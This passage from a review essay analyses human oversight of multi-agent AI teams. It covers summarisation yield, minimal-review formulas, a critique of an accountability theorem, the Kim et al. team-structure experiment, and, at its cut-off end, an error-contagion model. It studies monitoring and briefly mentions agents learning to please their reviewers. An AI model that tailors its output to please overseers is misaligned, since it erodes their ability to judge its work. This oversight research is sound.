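A large team may need several layers of coordinators, each summarising the work of the layer below. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models how many of the team's findings reach the final answer, which the paper calls the yield. In the model, an agent that summarises b items keeps each one with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the probability of keeping an item on its own and δ measures how quickly the probability falls as more items compete for space.

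If one agent summarises all N findings, the yield is C × N^(1−δ). With k layers, each summary covers only N^(1/k) items, but every finding has to survive k summaries. Multiplying the k survival probabilities gives a yield of:

C^k × N^(1−δ)

Smaller groups lose less at each step, but the losses from crowding multiply across the whole tree to the same N^(−δ). Each extra layer also multiplies the yield by C, which is at most 1, so adding layers never increases the number of findings that get through.

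Rong He estimated δ at 0.34 from 600 runs of AI research agents and C at 0.571 from about 16,000 search steps. In a separate set of team records, about one in sixteen instructions between agents went wrong. By these estimates, each extra layer keeps about 54% of the findings. Of 100 findings, about 12 would reach the final answer through one layer and about 6 through two. The true loss is probably smaller, because the estimate of C counts an item as lost even if the agent had no use for it.

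Layers protect the top coordinator, which keeps what it has read for the whole task, by giving it fewer items to read. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, a coordinator that reads 100 findings has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of reading no errors, while one that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). Rong He weighs this benefit against the lost findings and concludes that two or three layers are usually best.

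That conclusion holds only if a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. But in the four-agent calculation, an error survives until somebody catches it. If errors pass through summaries in the same way, a second layer gives the coordinator less to read but does not improve safety. Rong He also acknowledges that the model is too strict because it treats one wrong item as total failure.

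Layers have a similar mixed effect on a human reviewer. She can check ten summaries faster than a hundred findings, but the summaries do not show what their writers left out. To look for omissions, she has to read the layer below, which contains most of the material.

Pipelines lose information too. Banu proves that an agent receiving a hand-off can never have more information about an earlier result than the agent that produced it, and will have less if the hand-off omits something relevant. In an illustrative bug fix, one agent uses 300 tokens (units of text a model processes), while three agents working in sequence use 390 because the hand-offs require extra explanation and reconstruction.

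### The minimal oversight principle

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out the least oversight needed to meet a quality target and puts it where it improves the output most. In this theory, structure matters only because it affects how uncertainty, corrections and errors move through the team.

One result comes close to a formula for oversight burden. Let σ be the share of outputs that are correct before review, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of outputs that she reviews. The share that is correct after review is then σ + (1 − σ)cr. For this to reach a target T, she must review at least:

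r = (T − σ) / ((1 − σ)c)

In Azevedo's example, an agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the target accuracy is 80%. The reviewer then has to check at least 85% of the outputs. If the formula gives a share above 100%, reviewing everything is not enough, and the company needs better agents, better reviewers or a different structure.

The quarterly report example shows how much structure can change the burden under this formula. Suppose the company accepts one spoiled report in twenty, and a person catches 80% of the spoiled reports she reads. Without a coordinator, she must read 91% of the reports. With the coordinator from the table, she need not read any. If the company accepts only one spoiled report in a hundred, she must read 93% with the coordinator, and without one even reading every report is not enough. The figures with the coordinator assume that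 she still catches 80% of the errors it missed. If the two tend to miss the same errors and she catches only 40% of those that got past the coordinator, 2.4% of reports will still be spoiled when she reads them all.

Structure also affects where review is most useful. Azevedo simulates a team in which one agent supplies two others and a fourth combines their work. When the first agent fails, final output quality falls by 29%, even though the shared source barely affects average quality. Azevedo therefore recommends correcting the shared source rather than only the combined result. In the finance team, that means checking the figures when the first agent collects them.

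The theory deals with autonomy in two ways. The first is a warning about how companies decide to grant it. If an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches and corrects 70% of its errors, the delivered work is 90% correct. A manager who sees only the 90% may conclude that the agent no longer needs the reviewer. Azevedo calls this masking and recommends recording quality before and after correction.

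The second is an estimate of how long a team can run before a person has to step in. It takes the gap between the best quality the team can sustain and the target, subtracts a penalty for unpredictable workflows, and divides the result by the rate at which quality declines. For a reconstructed software project, this gives (0.86 − 0.75 − 0.046) / 0.012, or about 5.3 time periods. Autonomy is an output of this calculation but an input to Srivastava and Sah's model.

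The full allocation rule is harder to accept because it would give the most reliable agent less to do. It gives the largest share to tasks on which the agent succeeds about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much to tasks on which it succeeds 99% of the time. Those shares are sensible for dividing up a reviewer's attention, but the same variable also represents how much work the company delegates. Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations built on its own assumptions, so those results can confirm the algebra but are not evidence that real teams behave this way.

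### What the models establish and assume

In the four-agent calculation and in Azevedo's formula, the amount of review needed depends on how often the agents err, how many errors the reviewer catches and how many failures the company will accept. Autonomy level and interaction structure matter only if they change one of these quantities, or if a correction comes too late to help. None of the models in this section shows that a higher autonomy level by itself requires more review. Whether level or structure has the larger effect in practice is an empirical question.

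The models probably understate the effects of both structure and autonomy on human work, because they treat the reviewer's catch rate as fixed. In practice, that rate may be lower in a mesh than in a pipeline, and may fall if the reviewer rarely has to intervene.

In the team models, work also flows in only one direction. Azevedo's graphs contain no loops, and findings in Rong He's trees move only upwards. The models therefore leave out mixed feedback loops, which are the subject of a recent theorem about accountability.

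## A theorem on autonomy, feedback loops and accountability

When a person reviews an agent's work and sends back corrections, the two form a mixed feedback loop. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu, 2026) presents a theorem that if the AI agents in such a loop are autonomous enough, no division of responsibility for the results can meet four conditions that Tibebu considers minimal. The paper also states that without a mixed loop, a division that meets all four exists at any degree of autonomy.

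This theorem is the most direct formal statement of the view that autonomy alone does not determine whether people can govern a system. However, its proof has gaps, and the theorem is about blame rather than the work of review.

### The conditions and the measure of autonomy

Suppose a trading firm loses money and wants to give each person and AI agent involved a share of the responsibility, between 0 and 1. Under Tibebu's first condition, attributability, a person or agent gets a share only if their actions changed the probability of the loss. The foreseeability condition limits each share to the probability of the loss given what that person or agent knew and did. A trader who could foresee only a 30% chance of the loss can carry at most 30% of the responsibility. Non-vacuity requires at least one share to reach a chosen minimum, so that the firm cannot divide responsibility into shares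 too small to matter. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. All four conditions must hold for every type of outcome.

The theorem uses two kinds of autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent takes an action outside the set its supervisor would approve. An action is in that set if a policy that follows the supervisor's wishes would choose it more than half as often as a random choice would. With ten possible actions, the threshold is 5% of the time. Epistemic autonomy is the share of uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once one knows the supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 if human input fully determines the agent's beliefs and 1 if the supervisor's beliefs reveal nothing about them.

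Compound autonomy is executive autonomy multiplied by epistemic autonomy. Tibebu assumes that an agent follows its supervisor's wishes part of the time and acts on its own the rest. If executive autonomy is 0.8, other members can predict the 20% of behaviour that follows those wishes. If epistemic autonomy is 0.75, they can also predict a quarter of the other 80%. They cannot predict the remaining 60% (0.8 × 0.75).

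Compound autonomy differs from an autonomy level. Executive autonomy depends on whether the supervisor would have approved an action, not on whether anyone asked her. An agent at Feng and colleagues' observer level has an executive autonomy of zero if it always does what its user would want.

### The proof

Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in mixed loops, and let c be the number of members in the smallest mixed loop. Tibebu considers an outcome that only the members of this loop can affect, so by attributability nobody else has a share. To foresee the outcome, each member has to predict what the agents in the loop will do. Tibebu argues that this limits everyone's foresight to 1 − Λ. The c members can then carry at most c(1 − Λ) between them, but completeness requires them to carry 1. The conditions therefore conflict when c(1 − Λ) is less than 1, which is the same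 as:

Λ > 1 − 1/c

Tibebu calls 1 − 1/c the Accountability Horizon. (*Position is Power* (2025) uses the same phrase for each company's limited view of what the others in an AI supply chain have added.) The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The conflict does not depend on non-vacuity, but a high minimum share can lower the threshold. If somebody has to carry at least half the responsibility, Λ cannot exceed 0.5 in a loop of any size.

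### Trading, medicine and legislation

Tibebu works through three invented systems:

| System | Smallest mixed loop | Λ | Threshold | Most the loop can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Trading firm | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| Trading firm with more autonomy | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| Legislature | None | Any | None | No limit from the theorem |

The trading firm has ten people and eight AI agents. At an autonomy of 0.621, each member of the smallest loop can carry up to 0.379 of the responsibility, so its three members can carry all of it. At 0.700, each can carry only 0.3, so 10% cannot be assigned to anyone. At 0.784, the unassignable share is 35%. This share grows gradually from zero, and only the pass or fail result changes suddenly, although Tibebu calls the change a sharp phase transition.

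In the legislature, 20 officials and staff review the output of four AI systems before acting. The systems receive no feedback in the same decision cycle, so no mixed loop forms. The legislature therefore passes the theorem's test even if its AI systems are more autonomous than the trading agents. This contrast is the theorem's main support for the structural view.

However, whether there is a loop depends on how long a decision cycle lasts, which the theorem does not specify. For example, the finance officer's corrections affect the agents' work only in the next quarter. There is no loop if the cycle is a quarter, but if it is a year, she and an agent that uses her corrections form a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5.

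Tibebu introduces the problem with an AI system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' triage protocol. Strangely, the agent that allocates resources in the worked hospital example could be completely autonomous without changing the result. It exchanges information only with another AI agent, so it is not in a mixed loop and its autonomy does not count.

Nobody has measured these quantities in a working system. Tibebu suggests estimating them from approval records and from how often agents and people make different predictions. If each estimate could be off by 0.05, Tibebu would treat any system above 0.567, including the original trading firm, as possibly over the threshold for a loop of three.

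### Limited information does not limit foresight

The weakest step in the proof is the claim that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. Tibebu argues that each member has at most a fraction 1 − Λ of the information needed to determine the outcome, and then concludes that nobody can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ, which does not follow.

Suppose the trading firm makes a small loss on 99 days out of 100. Everyone can predict tomorrow's loss with 99% confidence without knowing anything about the agents' beliefs. At an autonomy of 0.700, the theorem would limit each member's share to 0.3, although each member's foresight is 0.99. Three members could each take a third of the responsibility without breaking any of the conditions. The main proof mistakenly leaves out the outcome's ordinary probability. An inequality in Tibebu's appendix includes it, limiting foresight to that probability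 plus a term for shared information.

Restricting the theorem to unlikely outcomes would not fix this, because its measure of information is an average. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) discusses a system that reveals only an eighth of the information in a secret on average, but reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Similarly, a trader might know little on most days but see a large loss coming on the day it happens. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that no fixed multiple of this average can limit how much an observation improves a guess.

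The bound is also doubtful for the AI agents themselves. An agent has access to its own beliefs, even if its supervisor does not. Tibebu applies the bound to agents because each one must also predict how other autonomous agents will respond. But a loop of one person and one AI agent contains no other AI agent. If the person approves everything, the agent may be able to foresee the outcome.

One possible repair is to count only how much a member's action raised the probability of the outcome, so that nobody gets a large share just because the outcome was likely anyway. This is closer to *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which judges an act against the alternatives. But the repair would make the shares smaller, so completeness would be harder to satisfy even in systems without loops.

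### Passing the threshold is not enough

Tibebu also claims the converse, that a satisfactory division exists whenever Λ is below the threshold. Members get shares in proportion to their foresight, so two members with foresight of 0.8 and 0.4 get two thirds and one third. This works only if the foresight values add up to at least 1, because otherwise scaling them up to total 1 pushes every share above its limit. Tibebu assumes that they do, but the bound in the proof cannot establish this because it sets only a maximum for foresight.

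The assumption fails in ordinary cases. Suppose an AI agent recommends a drug, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient suffers a side effect that occurs in 2% of patients. Neither the agent nor the doctor had any sign that this patient was at special risk. Each can carry at most 2% of the responsibility, so at least 96% is assigned to nobody. There is no feedback loop, and the agent may have done exactly what the doctor wanted. The claim that systems without loops pass at any level of autonomy is therefore false under Tibebu's own conditions. This situation is common because many of the failures that oversight is meant to prevent are unlikely in advance.

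A second problem arises when a company has several loops. Suppose the trading agents in a loop of three have an autonomy of 0.9. The loop can carry only 0.3, so it fails. Suppose another department has a mixed loop containing an obedient agent with an autonomy of 0.1. Λ is the lowest value in the whole company, so it falls to 0.1 and the company is supposed to pass. But the trading loop hasn't changed and, by the proof's reasoning, can still carry only 0.3, so each loop would need its own test.

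Tibebu's simulations could not have exposed these problems. They generated 3,000 random systems of five people and five AI agents and calculated the unassignable share of responsibility in each as 1 − c(1 − Λ). The share was positive in every system above the threshold and zero in every system below it, but this formula is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold of 1 − 1/c. Tibebu says that the experiments check internal consistency and do not show that the model fits real systems. Blanchette nevertheless accepts the impossibility as proven and uses it to interpret court cases involving AI.

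### Better monitoring counts as lower autonomy

Tibebu concludes that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem without reducing autonomy. For transparency, this follows from the definition. Suppose the trading agents have an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.78, so their compound autonomy is 0.702. The firm then buys a dashboard that shows supervisors more of what the agents believe. This lowers epistemic autonomy to 0.7 and compound autonomy to 0.63, and the firm passes. On Tibebu's measure the agents are now less autonomous, even though they may be making the same trades with the same permissions. Most people would say instead that the firm had improved its oversight.

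Conversely, if a supervisor stops reading the logs, her agents become more autonomous by definition. Compound autonomy therefore has the same flaw as Srivastava and Sah's automation scale, and it cannot be used to fairly test the claim that oversight burden follows autonomy level.

A supervisor who stops reading also foresees less, which lowers the maximum share of responsibility she can bear. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* avoids rewarding this neglect by allowing judgements of blame to use the probabilities a person should have had, such as those a driver would have known from reading about the risks. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* likewise suggests that what a doctor should have known may matter more than what he did know.

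### Who can carry responsibility

The proof requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. Tibebu argues that every mixed loop produces one, because an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the loop's members respond to one another. But an outsider can change the information those members respond to. The trading firm is densely connected, so people outside the smallest loop probably influence what happens inside it. If all 18 members of the firm could affect the loss and each could carry 0.3, their combined capacity would be 5.4, and the conflict would disappear.

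The developers who trained the agents and the executives who set their trading limits may also have contributed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility should reflect what each company in the supply chain contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. An article on AIhub warns that attributing a failure to a system's autonomy distracts from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

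The theorem is also more permissive than most laws because it lets AI agents carry shares of responsibility. In the original trading firm, the smallest loop contains at most two people. Together they can carry at most 75.8% of the responsibility, so AI agents must carry at least 24%, even though the firm passes. If only people could carry responsibility, a loop with one person would pass only at Λ = 0. So a company could be below the Accountability Horizon and still have no person who could answer fully for a loss.

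### Longer loops look easier to govern

Every extra member adds at most 1 − Λ to the loop's capacity, so longer loops can allow more autonomy. The trading firm at 0.700 fails with a smallest loop of three but would pass with a smallest loop of four. The fourth member could be someone who forwards messages and understands little of what the agents do, because the threshold depends on the number of members, not their actual foresight.

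Shortening a loop has the opposite effect. Suppose the firm at 0.621 lets one of its agents ask a supervisor questions directly and get answers. This creates a loop of two, so the threshold falls to 0.5 and about 24% of the responsibility becomes unassignable, unless the conversation also lowers the agents' autonomy. Tibebu advises companies to avoid small loops, for instance by preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same decision cycle. That might keep agents from learning to please their reviewers, but it would also prevent a reviewer from sending back a faulty draft for correction.

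The result conflicts with what *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls the problem of many hands, in which having many contributors makes it harder to find who caused a harm. The theorem measures how much responsibility the members could hold in total, not how hard it is to trace each member's actions. A loop of ten members may be able to hold a lot of responsibility and still take an investigator weeks to understand.

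The theorem also leaves out some of the most worrying loops. It assumes that reactions shrink as they travel around the loop, so that the members settle into one stable pattern. That assumption fails if trading agents respond to falling prices by selling more and more.

### Must responsibility add up to 1?

Tibebu anticipates the objection that a company might tolerate some unassigned responsibility. If the shares of responsibility need only add up to γ, the threshold becomes 1 − γ/c. With a loop of three, leaving 10% unassigned raises the threshold from 0.667 to 0.700, and leaving half unassigned raises it to 0.833. Tibebu replies that the conflict still exists at some higher level of autonomy, and that unassigned responsibility is hard to tell apart from a failure to find who was responsible.

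A stronger objection is that responsibility need not be a fixed quantity. If a fraudulent payment requires two signatures, the two clerks who sign it may each be fully responsible. Chockler and Halpern's formal measure allows this. It gives a person responsibility 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's action would decide the outcome. In an election won 5–4, each of the five winning voters is decisive and has responsibility 1, for a total of 5. In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have to change before one voter became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6, for a total of about 1.8.

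Tibebu's legal arguments for completeness are also weak. One relies on joint and several liability, under which each defendant can be liable for all of an indivisible harm, so the liabilities can add up to more than 1. Another relies on the NESS test, which gives a yes-or-no answer about whether an action was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats causation as typically all-or-nothing and degrees of responsibility as a separate extension of it.

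Tibebu proposes assigning responsibility to groups as well as individuals, but leaves the details to a later paper. One candidate method is the Shapley value, which divides a group's total contribution among its members by averaging how much each member adds across every order in which the group could form. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a scheme of this kind. The shares always add up to the group's total contribution, but a member's share can exceed what that member could foresee. A company that adopted such a scheme would have to decide whether it is fair to hold people responsible for joint effects that none of them could predict.

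Tibebu also says that the conflict disappears if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome, as in some Ubuntu and Confucian approaches to ethics. That change would not be enough, because the model assumes that anyone with no causal effect also has no foresight, so the foreseeability condition would still give outsiders a share of zero.

### Blame and the work of oversight

Even with a sound proof, the theorem would not show how the oversight burden changes with autonomy or structure, because none of its four conditions covers review time, how many errors a reviewer catches or whether a bad action can be undone. At most, it would support a version of the interaction claim about blame, that extra autonomy causes trouble only inside mixed loops.

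A system can be easy to supervise even when it is hard to assign blame for what it does. If the trading firm limits its agents to a small account and a program stops them after a minor loss, the staff may have little to check, even if 10% of the responsibility for each loss belongs to nobody.

The opposite can also happen. The officials in the legislature can read every summary and draft without forming a loop, and each may be clearly accountable for what they approve. But if the AI systems produce ten times as many drafts, the officials have ten times as much to read. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same problem in medicine. As a clinician's caseload grows, her formal responsibility stays the same, but the conditions she needs to exercise it get worse.

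## A controlled comparison of five agent structures

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team, in the most comprehensive experiment on interaction structure so far. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, and a later version added two more sets of tasks. It is best known for finding that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are weaker evidence for the structure claim than they sound, because independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as one.

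### The set-up

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining an AI model, one of the five structures and a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, command-line work and planning in the game Minecraft. The prompts and tools were the same for every structure.

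The independent teams had three agents. The centralised teams had a coordinator and three workers, and worked for up to five rounds. The decentralised teams had three agents that debated for three rounds. The hybrid was a centralised team whose workers could also send some messages directly to one another.

A team can do better than a single agent simply because it does more thinking. To rule this out, the researchers aimed to give every structure the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial.

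### The effect of a team depends on the task

Compared with a single agent, the change in success rate ranged from +80.8% for centralised teams on financial analysis to −70.0% for independent teams on Minecraft planning. The mean effect of using a team was −0.3%. (The earlier version, with four benchmarks, put it at −3.5%, with a confidence interval from −18.6% to +25.7%.)

The table compares single agents with centralised teams. The last column shows the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, so a figure below 1 means the team failed less often.

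| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Centralised team's success | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 1.00 |
| Workbench (office work) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 1.02 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 1.03 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 1.10 |
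| PlanCraft (Minecraft planning) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 |

The figures for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are averages over nine models, each tested on only 20 tasks per benchmark, so small differences there mean little.

Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to whether the work divides into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, and messages between agents use up budget that the agents need for reasoning. One company could have both kinds of work. Collecting figures for a quarterly report divides easily, but reconciling accounts may not if each correction changes the next balance.

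Whether a team helps also depends on how well a single agent already performs. The researchers estimate that teams tend to improve accuracy when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks, and tend not to above that. On the two coding benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat the single agent. The researchers call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

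### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did at each step. Kim and Liu (2026) described the measure in Google's post about the research, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often.

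That is impossible in this experiment. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. The ratio of team to single-agent failure rates was (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466), or about 1.18, for independent teams and (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466), or about 1.01, for centralised teams.

| Structure | Success rate | Ratio of failure rates | Trace-level error amplification | Mean turns |
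|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Every team amplifies errors by the trace measure, but decentralised teams do slightly better than a single agent by the ratio of failure rates, and only independent teams do clearly worse. The success rates in this table seem to cover only the original four benchmarks, since the single agent's 46.6% is exactly its average on those four. The results on Terminal-Bench, which the researchers added later, do not fit the usual account. Independent teams completed 35.0% of its tasks, about the same as a single agent, while centralised teams completed 27.8%.

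Kim and colleagues also measured factual errors. Structures in which agents check one another's work made 22.7% fewer on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Checking helped most clearly with omitted context, such as forgetting a figure established earlier. These omissions occurred in 15.8–25.2% of cases for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a coordinator can catch errors, but the effect is much smaller than the trace-level factors suggest.

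Even when the final answer is right, a human reviewer may have to work out whether an error in the trace affected anything. The trace measure might predict that effort, but the researchers did not test it with people. The measure also has little to do with Banu's theoretical bound, which would limit amplification to 3 for three independent agents.

In web research tests that mixed strong and weak models, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers for all three developers' models. With Anthropic's models, for example, teams with strong workers scored 42% and teams with a strong coordinator scored 37%. A company that uses its best model to check work may therefore get less accurate results than one that uses it to do the work.

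### Error amplification is a poor predictor of success

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to predict a configuration's success rate from the model's ability, the single agent's success rate, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination, including trace-level error amplification. If amplification explained why some structures fail, it should help predict success.

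Error amplification helps very little with prediction and is not a significant predictor by itself. In the earlier version, errors appeared to do more damage on tasks with many tools (coefficient −0.097, p = 0.007). With two more benchmarks, the coefficient changed sign and was no longer significant (0.022, p = 0.332).

In one related result, error amplification is associated with lower success when the single agent's success rate is high. This association does remain significant after an adjustment for the similarity of results within a benchmark (p = 0.030), but not after the researchers' separate correction for testing 19 predictors at once. It is also hard to interpret, because the regression gives every configuration with the same structure the same amplification factor. With only five distinct values, the regression cannot easily separate error amplification from other differences between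 the structures, such as the number of messages.

The regression as a whole also explains less than it first appeared to. In the four-benchmark version, adding the coordination measures raised the cross-validated R² (the share of variation explained in data the model was not fitted to) from 0.431 to 0.513. With six benchmarks, the full regression's R² is only 0.373.

Even so, the regression identified the best of the five structures for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. This is possible despite a low R² because choosing the best structure requires ranking the structures correctly, not predicting each success rate accurately. However, the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that were also used to fit the regression, and Kim and colleagues report that it predicts success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting.

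It was also poor at choosing structures for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research, it predicted each time that the hybrid would be best, but the hybrid never was. The best team raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 36% to 50% but GPT-5.2's only from 45% to 48%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that structure affects performance, but it does not give companies a formula they could apply to a new task or model.

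### How much there is to read

The turn counts are more relevant to oversight than the amplification factors. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent, decentralised teams 3.6 times, centralised teams 3.8 times and hybrid teams 6.2 times. The teams that catch more factual errors also produce more for a person to review.

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds reading each turn. A hundred tasks would take her 6 hours for a single agent, about 23 hours for a centralised team and about 37 hours for a hybrid. The systems that take longer to review would complete no more tasks: on the experiment's averages, the single agent would complete 47, the centralised team 46 and the hybrid 45.

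Turns are only a rough proxy for reading time, since a turn can be a sentence or a page. Reading load probably did rise for teams, though by less than the turn counts suggest. Kim and colleagues' figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as single agents. If all structures had used the same number of reasoning tokens, the teams' turns would have been much shorter and the total reasoning to read would not have risen. However, Yang and Shi (2026) note in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the original experiment reports its matched token budgets as an average and describes no limit enforced on each attempt.

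The researchers' settings also explain some of the difference. They allowed a single agent at most 10 steps, three debating agents up to 27 between them, and the workers in a centralised team up to 45. A company could set lower limits and get shorter records, but the work might be less accurate.

A team of agents can reduce the reviewer's work if she doesn't need to read every answer. Suppose an office wants 80% of its financial answers to be right, and she finds and corrects 80% of the wrong ones she reviews. By Azevedo's formula, she has to review 87% of a single agent's answers but only 57% of a centralised team's. The team saves her time if reviewing one of its answers takes less than about 1.5 times as long as reviewing one of the single agent's.

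That is plausible if she checks each answer against the company's accounts, since the number of agents that worked on it makes little difference. If she has to read the whole record to judge an answer, she would read an average of about 16 turns per task for the team, compared with 6 for the single agent. For PlanCraft, the team makes more work for her either way, because the share she has to review rises from 67% to 90%. So the same change of structure can raise or lower the burden of oversight, depending on the task and on whether she can judge the work from the final output alone.

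### Tests by other researchers

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service tasks, in which an agent talks to a customer and changes records under a written policy. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Their centralised team had a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and a policy adviser.

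The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. The single agent's success rate was clearly below 45% in only two combinations. The rule predicts that a team should help there, but the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. The researchers had limited the team's tokens to about four times what a single agent typically used. Without the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these two combinations, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still lost by 10 points in the other.

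The most relevant result for oversight is the number of wrongful writes, which are database changes that the correct solution does not include. Over 1,950 conversations with each system, the single agent failed this way 55 times and the team 43 times, a difference small enough to be chance. The single agent failed 126 times by never making a required change, compared with 268 times for the team, and the team ran out of tokens and failed in another 666 conversations. A supervisor mainly worried about wrongful writes would have gained little from the extra agents.

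This was not a fair test of centralised teams in general, because the coordinator could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the coordinator's orders to change records exactly as issued. Yang and Shi had planned to fix a problem like this and rerun the experiment, but they tested the fix on only a few tasks. They also outlined, but did not test, a version in which the policy adviser could veto an order, which would be much closer to a checkpoint.

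The study included a single agent that planned and reviewed its own work under the same token limit as the team. In the two combinations below 45%, it succeeded 36% and 27% of the time, compared with 12% and 19% for the team. This suggests that the losses came from dividing the work or hiding the tool descriptions, rather than from planning and review.

Their statistical criticism also applies to the original rule. With only 20 tasks per configuration, luck strongly affects a single agent's score. A lucky run raises its measured success rate and lowers the team's measured gain by the same amount, so teams can appear to help weak agents and hurt strong ones even if they do neither. In the test that got 15 of 16 cases right, the researchers also compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours the teams. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction behind the 45%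 threshold is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after adjustment for similar results within a benchmark.

Other studies also find that teams often do no better than single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents with equal reasoning budgets did at least as well as teams on questions that require several linked steps. This held across three model families. The paper attributes the result to information lost in communication, much as Banu's proof about hand-offs would predict. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment in which coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they shared work in pairs.

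None of these studies replicates the trace-level factors of 17.2 and 4.4. They mainly test whether teams succeed more often, so they cast doubt on the benefits of teams but don't show which structure spreads errors most.

### What the experiment did not vary

All the agents in Kim and colleagues' experiment worked without human approval, so the results cannot show whether a higher autonomy level needs more oversight. They also cannot test the interaction claim, which would require running the same structures at two or more autonomy levels. The experiment does not test the access claim either, because the agents worked on benchmark tasks where mistakes had no consequences outside the test, and a failed Minecraft plan and a wrong answer about a company's earnings each counted as one failure.

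No human reviewed the agents' work. A reviewer might find a centralised team's record easy to follow because the coordinator summarises it, or might find that reading 44 short turns from a hybrid team takes far more than six times the work of reading 7. The experiment also left out pipelines and teams that communicate only through shared memory.

Most of the teams had three or four agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their turn counts, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these predictions are extrapolated from only a few averages. In a smaller test of teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from a centralised team of more than five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams building web applications, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents.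 Total token use kept rising beyond that size, so even a team of the most efficient size can produce far more than one person can read.

The models are also old by current standards. The strongest in the main experiment included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the 45% rule is right, teams should become less useful on these tasks as models improve, but companies may give the better models harder tasks that a single agent still often fails.

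## How errors spread through agent teams and how hard they are to trace

Success rates show which teams fail more often, but not how an error spreads through a team or how long it would take to find. Researchers study this either by planting a known fault and tracking its effects, which makes the cause clear, or by reading the logs of failed runs, which shows the failures that arise on their own.

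### A contagion model of one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim as an infection. They draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. The state of agent i, written sᵢ, is the probability that it has adopted the claim, which means that it repeats the claim or relies on it. In each round, the state changes as follows:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

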